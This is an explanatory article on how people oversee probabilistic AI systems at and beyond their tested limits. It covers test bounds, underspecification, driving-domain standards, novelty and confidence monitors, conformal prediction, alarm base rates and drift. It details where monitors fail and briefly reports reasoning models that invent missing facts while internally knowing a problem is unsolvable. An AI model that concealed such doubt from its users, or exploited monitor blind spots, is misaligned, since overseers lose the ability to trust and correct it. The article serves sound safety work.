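# How human operators oversee probabilistic AI systems at and beyond their validated domain limits

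## What testing shows about a probabilistic model, and where it stops

Human oversight of an AI system means watching the system while it runs and stepping in when it goes wrong. The operator is the person who does this and who can correct, override, restrict or stop the system. Examples include a driver who supervises lane-keeping software, a radiologist who reads a scan after a program has marked it, and a control-room engineer who checks a demand forecast before switching power lines.

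Most of these systems are probabilistic. Their outputs come from patterns fitted to data, so any single output may be wrong even when average accuracy is high. Developers test such a system on a sample of conditions before releasing it. Its validated domain is the set of conditions for which the test evidence supports a stated level of performance. The operational design domain, the written specification of where the system is meant to work, may be wider. Operation outside the validated domain is a departure, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Operators have the least to go on during a departure, because the model's behavior comes from fitted patterns and the tests don't establish how well it performs under those conditions.

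### Why a model answers where it has no examples

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the mechanism with a toy curve. The true curve is a parabola, y = x², which represents a real process whose outcomes people want to predict. The learning program gets only eleven points, not the equation. Each point pairs an input x with its outcome y, and some points sit slightly off the parabola because real measurements contain errors. An engineer chooses a sufficiently flexible family of curves, and the program adjusts the curve's parameters until its predictions are as close as possible to the eleven known outcomes.

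The fitted curve nearly coincides with the parabola where the points are accurate and close together. Where the measurements are a little off, the curve is too, usually by a tolerable amount. In the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, there are no measurements to constrain the curve, and it drifts away from the parabola. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly up and down inside the gap and still fit all eleven points.

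A real model works the same way with far more numbers. The input might be every pixel value of an image, and the output a flag for whether a certain object is present. The fitted function is defined for every possible input, so an x from the middle of the gap produces a y that looks like any y from a crowded region. Unless engineers add a monitor, a technical check that warns of a possible departure or an unreliable output, nothing indicates that the input came from the gap.

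Many models attach a confidence figure to each output. For a model that sorts inputs into categories, the output is an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of each category given the input. Such a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs given with 90% confidence are correct. But engineers measure calibration on data, and they have no data in the gap. They can also estimate uncertainty in other ways, such as training several models and comparing their answers. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that these techniques take extra computation and expertise and are often missing from commercial systems.

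An input that looks ordinary can also fall into a gap. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was asked about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. Although the question stated that the surgeon was the father, the model answered that the surgeon was the mother, because the web is full of a very similar riddle in which that answer is correct. The question closely resembled a large amount of training text in wording but differed from it in meaning. This is one anecdote about one model, but it suggests why operators can't rely on their own sense of which cases are unusual.

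No theory predicts in advance how accurate a given model will be, so developers measure it. They hold back part of their data during training, run the finished model on that part and count the errors. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that this test set nearly always comes from the same collection as the training data. The test therefore measures the model's average performance on data similar to what it was trained on.

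*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets strict conditions for a valid measurement of a failure rate. Someone must first define the domain of use precisely enough that an independent engineer could draw random samples from it, and must set minimum performance levels that reflect the acceptable risk. The test samples must be independent random draws from that domain, and no information about them may have reached the training process, even through what the engineers know. A fixed, reusable test set eventually fails that last condition. The paper uses the analogy of a knife tuned on a few vegetables, which has one probability of failing in a private European kitchen and probably a different one in a restaurant. Its failure rate therefore means very little unless the kitchen is specified.

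### From one output to a whole job

A system that is usually right on each output can still make errors on most jobs that require many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of images but receives large items as up to 30 separate images. If errors are independent from image to image, the probability that it gets all 30 right is 0.95^30, or 21.5%, so the chance of at least one error on such an item is 78.5%.

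They also say that one should expect a wrong overall prediction from every use. That overstates their own figure, under which more than one item in five has no errors. Whether one misclassified image makes the verdict on the item wrong also depends on the decision rule. If one flagged image is enough to reject an item, a single false alarm rejects a sound item, but an item with three visible defects is still rejected when the model misses only one of them.

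The 78.5% chance of at least one error per item assumes that errors are independent across images. Images of one item share a camera, a light source and a batch of material, so their errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the model gets either all 30 images right or all 30 wrong, and the chance of any error on an item is just 5%. If the errors instead spread out as evenly as possible, every item could contain at least one. The average is 1.5 wrong images per item in all of these cases. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, reports the range of possible values when dependence is unknown and never assumes independence without evidence. For the inspection system, that range is 5% to 100%.

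Operators can spot 30 errors in a row, such as those caused by a smudged lens, more easily than 30 scattered errors. But when errors cluster, a neighbouring image is a poor check on the model's output, because whatever caused an error on one image has probably caused an error on the other.

A low error rate per use can still mean frequent failures when a system is used many times an hour. Safety standards for aircraft and cars set tolerable failure rates per hour of operation, and Lohn calculated what they would require of an image classifier that processes ten images a second. To stay within one failure per thousand hours, the loosest rate that the aviation standard quantifies, the classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. The best classifiers of 2020 erred more than once in a hundred uses. Engineers do build reliable systems from unreliable parts when something else catches the failures,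 and one safeguard they rely on is a person who has the chance to intervene.

### What a clean test record proves

A system that passes all n independent trials may still have a nonzero failure rate p. The probability of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%, because a system with any higher rate would have a greater than 95% chance of failing at least once. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/n.

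| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 0 | 100% | undefined |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluation methods, provides a real example of the row for 20 trials. It recorded no false signals over 20 components and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, within the 20% tolerance set beforehand. It explicitly offers no guarantee for unseen kinds of component or changed conditions.

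The bottom rows matter most for oversight. A driving system might have completed 3,000 trials without a failure, 30 of them in fog and none in snow. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below 0.1% over the whole mixture, but the bound for fog alone is about 10%, and the trials give no bound for snow. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the same split in drug safety, applying the 3/n rule to age and gender subgroups, where a side effect may be absent from the record only because few such patients took part.

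The figures for fog and for the whole mixture are compatible. Fog made up 1% of the trials, so a system that fails 9% of the time in fog would add only 0.09 percentage points to the overall failure rate. On a coast where it is foggy half the time, the same system would fail on at least 4.5% of trials, which is 45 times the bound on the certificate.

Splitting the record by condition also increases the risk of error, because each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and these chances add up across conditions. To keep the combined risk at 5% across 20 conditions, each bound needs 99.75% confidence. This raises the bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure from about 3/n to about 6/n. For thirty such trials in fog, the exact bound is then about 18%.

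All of this rests on assumptions that a test can easily violate. Three thousand video frames from 30 drives are not 3,000 independent trials; if frames from one drive succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is nearer to 30. The failure count also depends on how well the testers could detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical harms, recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long investigators looked whenever a report has zero events. The same check applies to tests of AI systems.

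A clean test record is also weaker evidence against rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of a security firm, calculates how far 520 harmless responses to hostile prompts should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. The responses favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but they favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is close to no evidence. Clean tests are therefore good evidence against common failures, and Kaur argues that critics who dismiss them have gone too far. For rare and catastrophic failures, even the largest feasible test set may not be enough.

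A developer might also ask about kinds of failure that have never turned up. This question matters for AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools and can fail in ways nobody listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem like a naturalist estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. Its method computes an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. This goes further than counting failures, but the test tasks must come from the distribution the agent will meet in use, or from one with a known relation to it. The limit therefore fails if the tasks change in an unforeseen way.

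### When use differs from testing

Distribution shift is a difference, sometimes a small one, between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models trained on images from particular MRI scanners that lose accuracy on other manufacturers' machines, and models for pneumonia and retinal disease that perform poorly on data from other hospitals. It also describes a drone-racing experiment in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat the drones after a small change to the track.

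In Lohn's experiments, accuracy fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to the human decline. Lohn therefore disputes the reputation for brittleness that stories like these have given AI, in which it works well up to some point and then breaks. The evidence ends at the edge of the validated domain, but performance may hold up for some way past that edge or may already be declining before it.

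A gradual decline in accuracy outside the validated domain makes the operator's job harder, because the operator can't simply ignore every output, as they could if all were wrong. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, for example, accepting every output lets through three wrong ones in ten (overtrust), while rejecting every output discards seven correct ones (undertrust). To avoid both, the operator has to judge each output individually, without test results to guide them.

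### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score often degrade in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. In the toy example, many flexible curves pass equally close to the eleven points but diverge in the gap. The held-out score cannot distinguish them, so the developer ends up with one of them almost by chance.

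To measure the effect, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted images. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies' accuracy still varied several times more there than on the ordinary test.

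D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training. They were tested on four types of camera that had supplied training images and on a fifth that had not. Accuracy varied more between copies on the fifth camera. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on all four known cameras had clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinician who had correctly learned how often the model was right when it reported 90% confidence on the known cameras would have had no grounds to assume the same rate on the fifth. Retraining the model could change the rate on the fifth camera again without changing its test score.

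Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading cues. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-fitted copy of the model would have learned to use it. Better data would fix that problem. With underspecification, the data may contain nothing false, but they do not determine which model training produces.

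D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing on deliberately shifted data as well. This extends the validated domain, but only to the shifts that testers thought of. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cautions that when the data fit more than one solution, a model may do well under one new condition by accident and fail unexpectedly under the next. The models in these experiments are small by present standards, and the size of the effect has to be measured separately in each current system.

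### What people are supposed to add

Regulators have turned to human oversight partly because technical safeguards leave some risk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition developed across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper defines the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

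"Deliberate" means that an organisation explicitly assigns the role and trains someone for it. To intervene, the overseer must be able to recognise that something is wrong and have the power to change what happens next. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer from the system's user, although a driver or a lone radiologist is both. They also extend oversight beyond the moment of use to include compliance officers and developers who track performance over weeks.

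Effective oversight can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, in which the person has to find the bad output among the good ones. The third is synergy, in which people override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone. Having a person present does not guarantee any of these, and a badly designed role can leave someone responsible for harm they have no means of preventing.

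Stadelmann and colleagues go further, arguing that procedures such as a sign-off step, a formal veto or a one-time validation cannot by themselves secure meaningful human control. By this they mean control that keeps the whole arrangement responsive to human reasons and leaves somebody answerable for the result. In their view, operators also need disciplined judgement and an understanding of how probabilistic models behave "at and beyond their domain limits". This requires functional awareness, which is knowing how the model represents uncertainty and how its reliability changes with conditions, and behavioural awareness, which is knowing how stress, time pressure and bias affect the operator's own use of the system. They propose to build both through co-learning, which is repeated joint practice that also feeds back into the system.

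The part of this claim about validation is well supported, since a single round of tests covers the conditions sampled, at the rates sampled, for the version tested. The part about operators has much weaker support. Stadelmann and colleagues argue from the mechanics of machine learning and older research on automation, using hypothetical military scenarios. They report no experiment in which operators who understood the model caught more errors than those who did not, and they concede that training could produce overconfidence. Nessler and colleagues instead put valid statistical testing first and human oversight second, though they consider oversight important. That ordering seems reasonable inside a well-defined domain. It is less helpful when the system leaves that domain, because the tests by definition did not cover those conditions.

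The claim could be wrong in two ways. A strict boundary with an automatic fallback, such as a safe stop whenever conditions leave the tested range, might keep people safe without requiring any understanding from the operator. Or understanding might not help, because an operator with four seconds to act and no independent view of the scene cannot use it.

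## Writing down the validated domain and detecting departures from it

Departures are hard to notice without a written description of the domain. Engineers usually list attributes of the situation, such as road type, rainfall or speed, with the permitted values of each. A usable description also states which combinations of values it permits and what test evidence supports them. Monitors then compare live conditions, inputs or outputs with that description, and each kind of monitor misses different departures.

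### What the driving standards specify

The operational design domain is an idea from automated driving, where standards bodies have developed a vocabulary for it. ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), sets out how to describe the domain as a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes. Static attributes include junctions and road geometry, and dynamic ones include weather, illumination and other traffic. Lower levels of the hierarchy are more detailed. For example, the standard lists type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface under "drivable area".

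The standard is mainly for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. A level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 car must reach a safe state without help. ISO treats the domain of a level 5 car as unlimited, so there would be no boundary to write down. The standard also distinguishes the operational design domain from the target operational domain, which is roughly the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is deployed. For example, if the local roads include tunnels but the specification does not, the developer knows before launch that departures will occur there.

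ISO 34503 drew on PAS 1883, a taxonomy that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) turns that document into a guide to applying the ISO standard and adds attributes for vehicle type and vulnerable road users. Neither document settles how a car should detect that it has left its domain. The draft that ISO (2022) put to a vote explicitly excluded monitoring requirements from its scope.

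A domain defined only by a range for each attribute includes every combination of values within those ranges, and some of those combinations are usually impossible or unsafe. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates a domain's taxonomy, meaning the attributes and their ranges, from its ontology, meaning the relations between the attributes. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

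Testing combinations of attribute values also takes many trials. Even a modest specification with six attributes and four values for each has 4^6 = 4,096 combinations. Putting the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, so doing this for every combination would take about 1.2 million trials. A balanced plan can instead cover every pair of values 300 times in only 4,800 trials, because each trial counts towards 15 pairs. But each bound then applies to an average over the other four attributes. A particular combination of three values, such as rain at night on worn asphalt, comes up in about 75 of the trials, which supports a bound of only 4% if there are no failures. A particular combination of all six values comes up about once.

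Terrier (2023) argues in *No Trust without regulation!* that the space of possible states is too large for tests to cover, and that even defining coverage is difficult. A developer can still write the number of trials beside each condition instead of a tick, so that an operator can tell a condition tested 2,000 times from one tested 20 times.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Sometimes experts can't write the domain down, because the relations between attributes depend on something as complicated as weather. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the boundary from recorded data instead. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point in a space with one axis per attribute. Around each anchor, the method places a bell-shaped function α_i(x) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new state x combines all N of these functions:

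α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors contribute 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest contribute almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A state counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The bells are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow around isolated ones, which therefore add little to the domain. If engineers also have examples of states outside the domain, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most at those states until the affinity at each one drops below a set maximum.

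The obvious alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after excluding one region of states. The hull wrongly classified 54.7% of test points from that region as inside. The affinity method misclassified 4.2%, and only 0.55% when it was also given other points from the region labeled as outside.

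This caution also led the method to reject many states inside the known domain. In a further test, the researchers chose a threshold intended to exclude at most 10% of states resembling the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the states inside that domain for the system's vertical component and 46% for its horizontal component, because the records did not cover large parts of it.

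A validated domain should leave out unvisited states because its boundary should follow the evidence, although the same omission would be a fault in a design domain. However, the method only shows where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the boundary. An engineer who used test records as anchors would learn where testing took place but would still need the counts of passes and failures. The researchers also haven't evaluated the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records. Its most practical feature for an operator is that affinity falls smoothly, so a display can warn the operator before conditions cross the boundary.

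### What nobody can list for a language model or an agent

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the operational design domain to AI systems in general. It replaces driving conditions such as roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the component or interface through which a hazard arises), protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets. Assessors work through combinations of these categories and record the hazards they find. One sample entry describes a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data represented those patients poorly.

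Khlaaf insists on a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. For oversight, this is the most useful part of the proposal, because it stops a developer from treating good results in one job as evidence about another. However, a category label such as "Human health, end user" identifies the relevant assessment but doesn't establish whether a given medical question lies inside the tested range.

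For a language model, that may be impossible to settle in advance. Rainfall can be measured on a scale, but there is no agreed measure of how much two requests differ in the respects that affect the answer. Similar wording is a poor guide, as the surgeon question from Stadelmann and colleagues showed. Developers also can't list everything that a request might leave out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't stated.

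Agents add another difficulty because their actions change the situations they face next. An agent that takes ten steps with 20 tools can follow any of 20^10, or about ten trillion, sequences of tool calls, before counting the contents of the files and web pages it reads. Khlaaf's categories do not cover these sequences.

Developers can still list the tasks an agent may take on, the tools and accounts it may use, how many steps it may take, and how much money it may spend. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce these limits. Similarly, a veterinary practice could put a form in front of a language model and make the animal's weight a required field, so that a simple check catches a missing weight. Such limits reduce the range of untested situations, but developers still need to test each kind of task to show that the model performs well within them.

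### Range checks and novelty scores

The simplest monitor compares each measured attribute with its permitted range. This takes little computation, and the operator can understand alarms such as "visibility below 100 metres". The monitor misses forbidden combinations of values unless someone has added rules for them, as well as anything that no sensor measures. It is also nearly useless on raw images, because every pixel of a meaningless picture lies within the normal range of brightness.

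For images and text, engineers often compute a novelty score from the model's internals. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, before choosing a category, and training examples of one category tend to form a cluster. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features e(x) to the nearest cluster centre μ:

d² = (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

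The matrix Σ describes how widely the features spread in each direction across the training examples, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where those examples varied little. A large distance triggers an alert.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that unusual features and unfamiliar inputs are different things. A classifier learns the features that separate its own categories, and its training doesn't require it to learn any others. The researchers trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A random dog picture scored as more novel than a random picture from the familiar categories only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

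A better formula could not have fixed that monitor. To estimate the best result any formula could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled features from both inside and outside the domain, which a real monitor never has. Even this classifier couldn't separate the harder sets, and an irreducible error of more than 5% remained with the largest model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. Real monitors did worse, partly because most features are irrelevant to detecting any given kind of outside input. Keeping only the relevant features improved the ranking score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best selection for one outside dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of outside input to expect can't choose the right features.

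Directly estimating how common an input is among the training data has a related problem. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same probability density to −2 and 2. An alarm based on that density therefore treats the two values alike, even though values near −2 are almost all familiar and most unfamiliar values are near 2.

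### Model confidence and disagreement between models

Another monitor uses the model's own confidence, raising an alarm when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a simple baseline in a 2017 paper, and Li and colleagues find that it remains competitive with the many scores proposed since. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known categories. A classifier for cats and dogs has no output for "neither", so it may label an airplane as one of the two with high confidence.

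Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with 14 image classifiers. They set each alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, confidence-type scores then missed more than 60% of the images from outside the domain. These scores also raised alarms on some familiar images. When a photograph shows several objects, the classifier spreads its probability among several correct labels, which can lower its confidence enough to raise an alarm even though such photographs are common in its training data.

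The same test on text is harder to interpret. A language model that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag as unfamiliar more than 95% of the examples from one outside collection and more than 92% from another. But the first collection poses the same kind of question about different sentences, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output, and an operator usually cares more about whether the output is wrong. Low confidence on a crowded photograph is a false alarm about the domain, but it may still be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. The results are strong evidence against treating high confidence as proof that an input is inside the domain, but much weaker evidence against using confidence to choose which outputs to check where someone has measured its calibration. People's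 reactions to a displayed confidence figure cause separate problems.

Rather than rely on one model's confidence, engineers can train an ensemble of models on the same task and raise an alarm when the models disagree. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that diverged from one another, which suggests that disagreement can detect some distribution shifts.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about which model is right. With enough training data, that uncertainty disappears, and the models may agree even on an unfamiliar input such as an airplane. In their experiment, detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew. They statistically approximated a set of models that differed only in the last layer, so the effect may differ in size for separately trained networks. The objection still holds for anything that none of the models learned.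 Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar, though disagreement is still a reason to investigate.

Training a model on examples from outside its domain mainly helps it detect similar examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outside its domain but failed on hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the outside sets, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%, making the classifier less able to handle some departures that would otherwise have been harmless. Li and colleagues recommend pre-training on many categories, which generally improves detection but does not remove the underlying problem.

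### Conformal prediction

All of these scores need a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers set aside 999 familiar examples, compute a novelty score for each, and set the threshold at the 950th smallest score. If a new familiar example is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 examples is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only at the top 50 ranks, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Beyond exchangeability, this guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the model.

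Christensen and colleagues set their affinity threshold this way. Other versions produce a set of possible answers, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", instead of an alarm. The set is designed to contain the correct answer 95% of the time.

The guarantee holds only when new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, and a departure from the validated domain breaks that condition. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% on cases inside the domain may detect 95% of the cases outside it, or none. A prediction set that contains the right answer 95% of the time in the tested hospital may do so far less often in another hospital. Exchangeability can also fail over time, for example if the calibration data come from summer and the new data from winter.

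Even inside the domain, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all inputs. If fog makes up 1% of familiar driving, the monitor could give alarms on half of the foggy inputs and 4.5% of the rest and still meet its target. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but only if they have enough foggy examples. Conformal prediction therefore works well for controlling how often a monitor gives false alarms, but a separate test is needed to measure how many departures the monitor catches.

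### Whether language models decline to answer

A language model can in principle monitor itself by abstaining when it can't answer a question. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how often this works. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones as a control. The unanswerable questions include ones that rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or lack necessary details. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard problems and deleted the information needed to solve them. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if it answered part of the question. A smaller language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

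Across 20 models, the rate of correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing patient details. Larger versions of the same model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, did hardly any better. The models seldom declined a question they should have answered, so a refusal was a fairly reliable warning, but they often answered questions they should have declined, so the lack of a refusal meant little.

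Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems but often invented the missing information in the unanswerable ones. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not state this in their answers. Monitoring the reasoning might therefore reveal doubt that the answer omits. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, more of the apparent abstentions were mistaken.

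An instruction describing when to abstain improved the results without many more unnecessary refusals, so it is worth adding. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison on reasoning rests on two pairs, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a current model abstains. The benchmark also concerns questions without a definite answer, but a question that has one can still lie outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the model.

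### How many alarms are real

A monitor's error rates don't directly give the chance that an alarm is real, because that also depends on how common departures are. If a share p of inputs lies outside the domain, and the monitor flags a share d of those inputs and a share f of the familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the domain, so 100,000 inputs include 100 that are out of domain. A monitor that detects 95% of out-of-domain inputs and wrongly flags 5% of in-domain inputs will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Under 2% of its alarms are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove nearly all of the false alarms, but a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too.

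| False-alarm rate | Detection | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Departures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 40% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |

The row with 40% detection is slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues found for confidence-type scores at that false-alarm rate. In the last row, the monitor raises 160 alarms instead of about 5,000, and more than a third of them are real, but it misses 40 departures instead of 5. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed departure does and whether anything else would catch it.

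The probability that an alarm is real also changes with the conditions. If a foggy week raises the share of outside inputs to 1 in 10, the monitor in the first row produces 9,500 true alarms and 4,500 false ones, so 68% of its alarms are real. An operator who had learned to dismiss alarms during a year with few outside inputs would be wrong most of the time.

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm helps most when they make different errors. If each has 95% detection and 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, together they detect 90% of departures with only 0.25% false alarms, and about 27% of the joint alarms are real. But monitors that use the same features tend to fail on the same inputs. Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding a confidence score to a distance score. A rain sensor and a novelty score are more likely to make different errors than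 two scores computed from one network.

When a departure lasts, engineers can detect it more reliably by counting alarms over many inputs than by reacting to each one. Fog, for example, covers thousands of consecutive video frames, so they can count alarms over the last 100. Even a poor monitor that flags 5% of familiar frames and only 40% of foggy ones would produce about 5 alarms in familiar conditions and 40 in fog. A limit of 20 would separate the two almost perfectly if the frames were independent, but they aren't, so engineers have to set the limit from recorded drives. Counting also delays detection and can't catch a single strange input, such as one unusual X-ray among hundreds of ordinary ones.

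### Drift that raises no alarm

Some departures are too gradual for any single input to stand out. Stadelmann and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what they call a quiet failure. A military system flags sharp deviations from learned norms in movement or communication, but it may raise no alarm if the patterns shift slowly, even though experienced analysts would be concerned. The system works as intended, but its designers did not build it to treat slow change as significant.

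Operators can miss a gradual drift even when a monitor checks every input. Suppose a monitored quantity is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags values above 3 or below -3, which is about 3 inputs in 1,000. If the mean rises by 0.01 a day, after 100 days it has moved by a full standard deviation, and the monitor flags about 23 inputs in 1,000. More than 97% still pass, and each alarm looks like the isolated alarms that operators have seen before.

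A shift that is hard to see in individual values can be clear in their average. With 1,000 inputs a day, the daily average normally varies by only about 0.03, so a shift of 1 from the validation-period average is unmistakable. Comparing each day with the previous one would miss the shift, because a daily change of 0.01 is smaller than the ordinary difference between two days. A monitor that continually updates its baseline has the same problem. Engineers therefore need to keep a fixed reference sample from the time of validation, even if they also use a recent one.

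Even this comparison misses a departure if the inputs look the same but the correct output has changed. After thousands of households install heat pumps, a model that forecasts electricity demand from temperature and day of the week will still receive familiar inputs, but its forecasts for cold days will be too low. Only later measurements of actual demand, or somebody who knows about the heat pumps, can reveal the departure.

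### A domain record

Operators and developers can keep all of this in one shared table. The example below is for an imaginary driving system that completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Each bound is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that row taken alone.

| Condition | Evidence | Monitor | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 2,400 trials; bound 0.12% | Light and rain sensors | Low sun that dazzles the camera |
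| Dry, night | 400 trials; bound 0.75% | Light sensor | Unlit roadworks |
| Rain, daylight | 170 trials; bound 1.7% | Rain sensor | Spray from lorries after the rain stops |
| Rain, night | None | Rule combining both sensors | Delay before the rain sensor responds |
| Fog | 30 trials; bound 9.5% | Visibility estimate, counted over 100 frames | Short patches of fog |
| Snow | None | Temperature limit and novelty score | Old snow hiding lane markings on a mild day |
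| Gradual change in roads or traffic | 3,000 trials as a fixed reference | Weekly comparison of averages | New meaning behind familiar inputs |

The table needs rows for combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. The tests include both rain and darkness, so separate range checks would accept rain at night even though no trial combined the two.

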